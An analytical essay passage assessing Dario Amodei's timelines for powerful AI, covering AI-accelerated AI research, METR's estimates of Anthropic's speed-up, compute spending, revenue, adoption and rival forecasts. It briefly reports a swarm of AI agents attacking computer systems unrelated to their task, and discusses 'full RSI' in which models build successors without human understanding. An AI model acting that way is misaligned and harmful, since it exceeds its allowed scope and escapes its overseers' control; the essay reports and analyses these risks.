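Patel's other doubt came from his own business. He employs video editors who spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asks a language model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does what he calls a seven-out-of-ten job, and he can't help it improve as he would an employee. He thought AI would change the world much less if it couldn't improve in this way.

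Amodei answered that AI might not need to learn on the job as people do. A new programmer may take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code and start work. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because so much of what an employee needs to know is already written down. Amodei replied more broadly that models gain enormous general knowledge in training and can then learn from whatever text they are given, called the context. He thought these two abilities "may just be enough" for a country of geniuses, though he wasn't sure.

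Context length limits the second ability. Amodei said that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. At Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 tokens of human thought per working day, a million tokens is about four days. Patel's editors learn for six months, or about 125 working days, which comes to 30 million tokens. To learn over that period, a model would need a context 30 times longer or a good way to decide what to keep.

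Amodei called longer contexts an engineering problem rather than a research problem. Developers have to train the model on longer texts and then find enough memory to run it. Patel was sceptical because contexts had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but much more slowly after that, and because users reported that models got worse as the context filled up. The million-token sessions in the AgentX hardware test suggest that commercial agents in 2026 were still working with days of experience at a time.

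Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes a deeper version of the objection. As Patel paraphrased it, a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice tasks to use a spreadsheet. Amodei accepted that models need far more examples than people and called this a puzzle. He argued that a human brain starts with structure from millions of years of evolution, whereas a model starts from random numbers, so training must also supply some of what evolution gave the brain. On this view the inefficiency matters little, because the developer trains the model once and every copy benefits.

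That works for skills that many jobs share, such as using a spreadsheet, but not for one employer's preferences, which no training set contains. METR's time horizons are also a weak guide here, because the people it times are newcomers to each project, whom METR compares with new hires or freelance contractors. A model could match a newcomer's first day at a thousand companies and still be worse at each one than an employee who has worked there for a year.

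The results from real workplaces are consistent with this concern, since both Epoch AI's tasks and OpenAI's came from organisations whose staff know things an outsider does not. But the models could instead have failed for lack of skill. A better test would be to give a model the same job for six months and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first. If it improved as much as a new employee does, Patel's objection would be much weaker.

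## The argument from AI building its successors

In his second argument, Amodei shortens "a few years" to one or two. AI writes much of Anthropic's code, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that this was "already substantially accelerating" the company's work on its next models. Better models then write better code, so the pace should keep rising. He thought this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI builds the next without people.

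That point falls in the same window as powerful AI, so it would come too late to explain an early arrival. The forecast depends on how much AI helps before then, while researchers still run the process. Suppose powerful AI was three years of ordinary progress away in January 2026. If AI's help made progress 1.5 times as fast on average, powerful AI would arrive in two years. If it made progress three times as fast, powerful AI would arrive in one. A 20% speed-up would save only six months, and powerful AI would arrive after the window. The argument therefore works only if the speed-up is already large or is growing quickly.

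### One turn of the loop

Researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write code to try it, run an experiment, and judge the result. They put the changes that work into the next large training run, test the new model, and start using it for the same work. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from Anthropic's research institute, is the most detailed public account of AI's part in this process.

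AI has taken over coding more fully than any other step. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is a stricter count than the 90% that Anthropic's leaders have quoted, which includes scripts and experimental code. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing code, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer, which the company's own analysis found would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site.

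Claude is also very good at running experiments when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so these figures are not real-world training speed-ups.

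In a harder test, Claude agents designed their own experiments to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

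People still have a clear advantage in choosing what to try. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. To run a project alone, a model would have to match the researcher's good decisions as well as catch the bad ones.

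Computing power is harder for AI to supply. Models can write more efficient code, so the same chips do more, but a new data centre still needs chips, electricity and builders. Faster coding can make the shortage worse, because researchers may prepare ten times as many experiments but have enough chips for only a few of them. Anthropic already has "far more" new ideas and tools than it can pursue. It expects that even in a fully automated loop, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and on discoveries of more efficient ways to use it.

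Finally, someone has to judge whether the new model is better and whether it is safe to use. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they rapidly improve. A mistake at this stage can be worse than a bug, because a model with an unnoticed flaw goes on to help build the next one. Epoch AI has started to test the whole process, and Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reported that early evidence suggests AI cannot yet automate it.

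Anthropic argues that human judgement may matter less than it seems. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, all of which Claude does well. Even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This is a good argument that progress will speed up, but as long as some of the work goes at human speed, it will limit how much.

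### Why faster coding gives a smaller overall gain

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives that limit. The same rule caps the gain from adding copies to a project that is partly sequential. If a part that takes up a share p of the time becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is 46% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, the work as a whole goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the work would go only 1.85 times as fast, because the other 54% would take as long as before.

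| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.85 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

The overall gain becomes dramatic only when AI speeds up nearly everything. Amodei accepts this. He cited Amdahl's law to Patel and described a "soft takeoff" in which the speed-up climbs gradually, for example from 10% to 20%, 25% and 40%, as Anthropic removes the obstacles one by one.

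Greenblatt has estimated that engineers working ten times as fast would make AI progress about 70% faster. He used a different model, and this formula gives the same result when the share is 46%. That figure is not a measurement of how researchers spend their time.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. The gain would be larger if researchers used the added coding capacity to make their experiments more efficient, saving scarce chips. It would be smaller if the extra code piled up waiting for review and the extra experiments had to wait for chips.

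Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 therefore needed a massive speed-up very soon. In the schedule Greenblatt worked out for it in his article for Redwood Research, AI would make research engineers about 1.3 times as fast in October 2025, 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and 5 times in September.

### Estimates from inside and outside Anthropic

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why no company had pulled away from its rivals if the best coding model makes its owner much more productive. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had instead kept overtaking one another. Amodei answered that the effect had been too small to matter until recently. He guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He added that some competitors used Anthropic's models internally, which would spread the benefit.

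A speed-up of 15–20% is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "substantially accelerating" in his essay a few weeks earlier. With coding at 46% of the work, it would mean that coding had become about 1.5 times as fast, somewhat behind Greenblatt's schedule. It would also bring powerful AI forward by at most a few months. Amodei based his case on the growth of the speed-up, which had at least tripled in half a year, but two guesses by one person are a weak basis for a growth rate.

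Patel also raised a trial in which developers felt more productive with AI but were slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers gave 16 developers 246 tasks in large projects the developers had worked on for five years on average, and randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

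Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and saw the results every few months in new models. This is only a partial answer, because pressure does not make people good at judging their own speed, and new models also depend on more chips and more staff. But the trial does not settle the question for Anthropic either, because it used tools from early 2025 and its participants knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help.

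METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now cut the returning developers' time by 18% (range: 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits' time by 4% (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero change. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" about how large the gain had become. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

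Staff surveys have the opposite problem, since enthusiasts may overestimate their gains. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's earlier findings. METR (2026) also doubted an earlier survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, because of its small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Greenblatt evidently doubted the March figure. In a post listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he said he would radically shorten his timelines if it were true.

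Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it said this "almost certainly" overstated the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute, pointed out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. For example, if engineers once spent half their time on other work and every project needs a fixed amount of it, even instant coding could only double the number of projects they finish. An eightfold rise means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers are writing more code for each useful result. Some of the code is certainly for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought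 would have taken a person four years.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

In September Amodei attributed the "drastically faster" progress he had seen since roughly the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build its next generation. Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

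METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed came from a separate assessment. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the doubling applies to well-specified tasks and is measured against March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

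METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. That guess fits Amodei's low estimate in February if AI's contribution grew quickly during 2026. It also suggests that AI is speeding up much of the work besides coding. If coding were 46% of the work and the only part AI sped up, then by Amdahl's law it would have to be about 30 times as fast for AI alone to make progress 1.8 times as fast.

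This is the best evidence for Amodei's second argument. At twice the ordinary pace, three years of progress takes 18 months, which is within his window. But the finding covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest. It also doesn't show a sudden change in the summer, since METR dates the faster pace from the previous October. Outsiders can't check the finding properly either. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

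When METR included models from all developers, the pace was only 1.4 times the earlier pace. Anthropic may be pulling ahead, which is what Patel thought should happen to the company with the best coding model. METR offered two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that people were discovering software vulnerabilities and mathematical results faster than before, but found no appreciable acceleration in the optimisation of algorithms. The records it studied included public contests to train small models quickly, where AI had contributed some of the entries. METR called this something of a puzzle, because AI had done so well on individual optimisation problems. Optimising algorithms is much closer to AI research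 than finding vulnerabilities is, so the result is evidence against a large speed-up in AI research by the summer, at least outside the leading companies. Anthropic's best internal tools might not have affected public contests yet.

Google DeepMind's safety reporting also suggests that AI has not yet transformed research there. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's description of its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's warning levels for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached. FutureSearch judged that Google DeepMind was still well short of these levels in October 2026, and estimated a chance of about 31% that it would report crossing one before the end of 2027.

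In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for any help AI gives scientists in designing, training and debugging its successors, which could contribute a lot and still stay below the company's warning levels. Neither those levels nor a faster release schedule measures the rate of progress, so this evidence is weaker than METR's.

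Forecasters have drawn strong conclusions from METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and noted that METR had seen no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The extrapolation is naive because it extends one rough estimate from one company. Jack Clark was more cautious. In May he told Axios there was a better than 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, which is almost a year after Amodei's window ends.

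In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, so the company's internal warning system may have been late.

### A forecaster who can affect the outcome

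Unlike most forecasters, Amodei can influence the events he forecasts, because he decides when one of the leading AI companies trains its next model. In January he called the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", which democracies could risk if they denied their rivals advanced chips.

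By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He cited the faster progress and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, listed by 80,000 Hours, calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development.

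Amodei has come to support slowing AI development, but in November he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws including a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The limit is meant to prevent what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors one after another without human intervention or understanding. He wrote that AI "isn't yet capable" of this but might be in the near future.

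Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and said it would try a 14-day waiting period of its own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the training delay. The median estimate was that it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thought was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run with better methods.

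Waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the loop, and the delays add up as each model helps build the next.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

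These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Of the two milestones, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is closer to powerful AI, so even a 60- to 90-day wait would move the end of Amodei's window only from January 2028 to about May or June of that year. If powerful AI has still not arrived by 2029, these measures would explain only a small part of the delay.

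## The gap between arrival and effects

In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that even if powerful AI is only one to two years away "in a technical sense", many consequences for society "may take a few years longer to occur". This is why he can think both that AI "more capable than everyone" may be one to two years away and that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years.

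The two periods overlap, so the length of the lag can't be worked out from them. AI might disrupt half of entry-level jobs before powerful AI exists, since those jobs require far less than a Nobel laureate's ability. A delay of about three years would fit only the later end of the one-to-five-year range. Amodei gave the same range in 2025, so its latest date has moved from 2030 to January 2031. He describes the 2025 prediction as being about AI "displacing" jobs, but in the footnote he writes "disrupting", which could include jobs that change without disappearing.

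### What limits a very intelligent agent

Amodei explained his reasons for expecting a lag in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists use "marginal returns" for the extra output that comes from adding a little more of one thing, such as labour, while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He guessed that five things limit even a very intelligent agent:

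- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even an extremely powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
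- Human institutions. Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as he thinks they did with nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation uses a minimum amount of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first but less over time, because AI could loosen some of them. It might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals, or help governments run clinical trials more efficiently. Even with these limits, he suggests the economy could grow by 10–20% a year, doubling every four to seven years.

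He also assumed that powerful AI would probably build still more capable AI, but that the same limits would reduce the effect. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, because a much more capable successor might find ways around the limits sooner, making the lag shorter than he expected.

### From an idea to a patient

Suppose a new drug takes ten years: three of thinking and planning, two of laboratory and animal experiments, four of human trials and one of regulatory review. An AI that thinks 100 times faster than people would cut the thinking and planning to 11 days. If nothing else changed, the drug would still take just over seven years, making the project only 1.4 times as fast.

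Amodei thinks a drug could take about one year from start to finish, which is possible only if the trials become much shorter. He argues that better drugs would shorten them. Trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of patients in each group and d is the size of the drug's effect, divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a drug four times as effective needs only 25. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough.

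However, a small trial can miss rare harms even when the drug has a strong effect. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, a group of 25 has only about a 2.5% chance of including such a case. Some benefits are also slow to appear however good the drug is, and Amodei notes that ageing "plays out over decades". He hopes that better animal and cell models, or even simulations, will reduce the need for repeated trials.

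After approval, someone has to manufacture the drug and get it to patients. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the COVID vaccine to everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine.

The delay for a single drug matters less if AI can develop many at once. Amodei expects powerful AI to make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because running more copies of the AI doesn't shorten the waits within each project. If powerful AI arrived between January 2027 and January 2028, the five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038.

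### Patel's question about computing power

Some economic effects come before the technology. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that data-centre spending was already contributing to growth in the United States, and he called it "anticipatory investment" by people who expect AI to make the economy grow. In February, Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't investing more on the same expectation. Amodei had presented the company's purchases of computing power as more responsible than its competitors'. Patel argued that if a country of geniuses was a year or two away and would be worth trillions of dollars, Anthropic should want the biggest data centre it could get. Its caution seemed more consistent with expecting powerful AI later.

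Amodei replied that a company has to order data centres one to two years before it needs them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring that rate to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year, starting then. The table shows what would happen if growth fell short.

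| Growth from the start of 2026 | Annual revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Amodei said that Anthropic would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion, and that no hedge could prevent it. He was less sure about revenue than about the technology. Trillions of dollars in revenue might start to come in one or two years after powerful AI arrives, and he could "stretch it to five", though he doubted it would take that long.

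Patel pointed out that Anthropic wouldn't have to wait for customers, because its geniuses could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei doubted that spending $1 trillion a year would be much better than spending $300 billion. Patel answered that the larger sum would be much better if a competitor was spending it. Amodei conceded "some gain", but said that if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, spending the larger sum would ruin the company.

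He added that the AI industry as a whole was building on the scale Patel had in mind. He roughly estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and triple that amount each year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion that year.

Amodei's reply is good, because a trillion-dollar purchase would pay off only if powerful AI arrived on time, customers quickly paid for it, and enough of them paid Anthropic. Even if AI had a 50% chance of arriving on time, and customers then had a 50% chance of quickly paying for it, the chance of both would be only 25%. Anthropic's restraint therefore shows that he was not close to certain about the date and the revenue together, as he had already told Patel when he called the date a hunch.

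The amount of computing someone buys may not show when they expect powerful AI. Someone who expected it in 2027 and slow sales afterwards might buy the same amount as someone who expected it in 2035. Patel similarly said that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with waiting ten years for AI to generate trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this, saying it was hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions in revenue before 2030.

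### Revenue and contracts since then

Anthropic usually reports "run-rate revenue", typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). This figure rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and $47 billion in May. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that it reached $80 billion at the end of October. Steady tenfold annual growth, which Amodei had been afraid to bet on, would have brought it to only about $61 billion by then.

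Growth was slowing, though. According to Sacra, revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year. Amodei said that slightly faster growth, fivefold, would bankrupt a company that had bought enough computing for tenfold growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and thought growth would probably pick up again.

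Anthropic's computing commitments also grew quickly. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total in October at up to $750 billion. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its AI is little used, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. By 10 November the total had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

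These contracts commit far less per year than the bet Amodei had refused to make, which was $1 trillion a year. They run for up to two decades, and about $452 billion falls due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of $106 billion a year. Some can also be ended early. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* describes a deal with SpaceX, worth up to $45 billion, that either company could end with 90 days' notice.

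Anthropic could probably afford these contracts without powerful AI. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale and a private placement then raised about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), though about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, Anthropic would take in another $288 billion by the end of 2030. The total, about $537 billion, would cover the contracted computing and leave $85 billion for staff and everything else, which would be tight. The contracts are therefore mainly evidence that Anthropic expects to keep and expand its present business, and only weak evidence that Amodei expects a country of geniuses.

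Anthropic's planned growth is also fairly modest by the industry's standards. 22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that the company's computing power would grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. That is roughly a doubling every year, whereas Amodei expected the industry's annual construction to triple.

Because Anthropic had been cautious about ordering computing, it had to buy $5 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. Sacra reports that this was the main reason Anthropic's profit margin fell. Patel had been right that it should have ordered more in advance. But customers wanted the models Anthropic already had, so the shortage is weak evidence of when powerful AI will arrive.

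### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Patel also argued more broadly that "diffusion is cope", by which he meant that people blamed slow adoption when the real problem was that the AI couldn't do the work. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring a person is slow and risky. Patel argued that AI should be easier to take on, since it can read a company's messages and files in minutes and its copies can share what they know. An employer that has checked one copy can also hire more without risking a bad candidate. If employers still prefer people, he concluded, slow diffusion isn't the reason.

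Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer at a large company can set it up as easily as one at a startup, but large companies adopt it many months later than startups do. Lawyers and security staff must approve it, executives must decide it is worth perhaps $50 million, and managers must plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. In the January essay, Amodei predicted that startups would speed up adoption by helping older companies use AI or by taking their business. He thought slow diffusion would "merely buy us time".

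Patel's criticism applies better to people who say that today's models are already AGI and only need to be adopted than it does to Amodei. He rejects that view and mostly uses diffusion to explain delays after powerful AI arrives.

Even so, some of the obstacles Amodei mentioned are abilities that models lack. He said that models' unreliability at using a computer screen was "actually blocking deployment". He also said that a company may have to rewrite old software before it can use AI, and that the model could do this but somebody had to tell it to. A good employee would often notice the problem and suggest the fix. Powerful AI should remove these obstacles, leaving those that depend on other people's permission or trust. A long lag is therefore more plausible in medicine, where experiments and trials take time, than in office work.

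A simple formula shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Let a be the share of suitable work that employers give to AI, and c the share of that work that AI completes well enough without a person's help. The share of all suitable work that AI completes is then

E = a × c

If E is 10%, employers might be giving AI a tenth of the work and getting all of it done, or giving it all the work and getting a tenth of it done. Economy-wide statistics measure only E. To measure c, researchers need to look at people who want to use AI for everything and don't need anyone's permission. Patel, who is close to being such a person, has tried for years to build AI tools for simple text tasks and still hires people to do them. OpenAI's researchers also have easy access to AI, but their agents finished only 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks the researchers gave them. Both cases suggest that AI's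 lack of ability was still a major obstacle in 2026.

Revenue is much harder to interpret. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of them had presumably already got legal and security approval. They might have been extending the same tools to more staff, which would be diffusion, or finding that newer models could do more. Anthropic could separate the two by tracking how much customers use one unchanged model. If use kept growing for a year or two, that would mean adoption had been the bottleneck, whereas if it levelled off until a better model came out, the bottleneck had been the models' ability.

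A six-month trial like the one that would test learning on the job could settle the question more directly if the company also gave a newly hired remote worker the same job, documents, accounts and manager as the AI. If the AI did worse, slow adoption could not be the explanation. If the AI did at least as well in many such trials, at a lower cost, and most employers still didn't use it, Amodei would have strong evidence that slow adoption was the cause.

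AI companies should be the first to pass this test, because they can use their own models without a customer's approval. If one of them announced that it had powerful AI but still relied on people for most of its research a year later, slow diffusion would be a weak explanation.

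## What other forecasters expect

Forecasters who talk about "AGI" are often dating different events, so comparing their dates with Amodei's means first checking whether each milestone is easier or harder to reach than powerful AI. If any system that reaches milestone B must already have reached milestone A, then by any date t

P(B by t) ≤ P(A by t)

A forecaster who gives an easier milestone a 65% chance of being reached by the end of 2027 should give powerful AI at most a 65% chance by then. That forecaster's estimate for powerful AI could be 60% or as low as 5%.

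Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He means an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is far below a Nobel laureate's level. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026).

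OpenAI has a narrower target, an automated AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts a similar milestone called the "Superhuman AI Researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The update also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its author's own odds for the automated researcher.

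The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked about a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Compared with powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | Easier |
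| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years | Similar or harder |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 | Easier, since it covers one field |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Easier, since it covers one field |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Harder in breadth, with no required number of copies |
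| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Easier, since it covers one field |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | November 2025 | Powerful AI, by his own test | About 6% by early 2027 | The same |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2050, if this century | Less skilled, but in more occupations |
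| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Beats 90th-percentile professionals | Median 2047, if this century | Less skilled, but in more occupations |

### The forecasts closest to Amodei's

Hassabis's window runs from October 2028 to October 2029, so it starts nine months after the window in Amodei's January essay ends, but it overlaps with the end of the "one to three years" Amodei mentioned to Patel in February. Legg's 65% is compatible with Amodei's even odds, but it is for AI with a typical person's abilities. That standard is so low that Legg's forecast is also compatible with powerful AI arriving many years later.

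OpenAI's date is a goal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he announced it that the company might miss it. OpenAI also aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced one that month. This is a point in favour of the schedule, although the intern handles well-defined tasks, which somebody still has to define.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved the most. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could take over all of a company's coding as mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic's faster progress. By November, Lifland thought a Superhuman AI Researcher was likely in 2027, although that is a harder milestone than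 the coding milestone he had expected in 2030.

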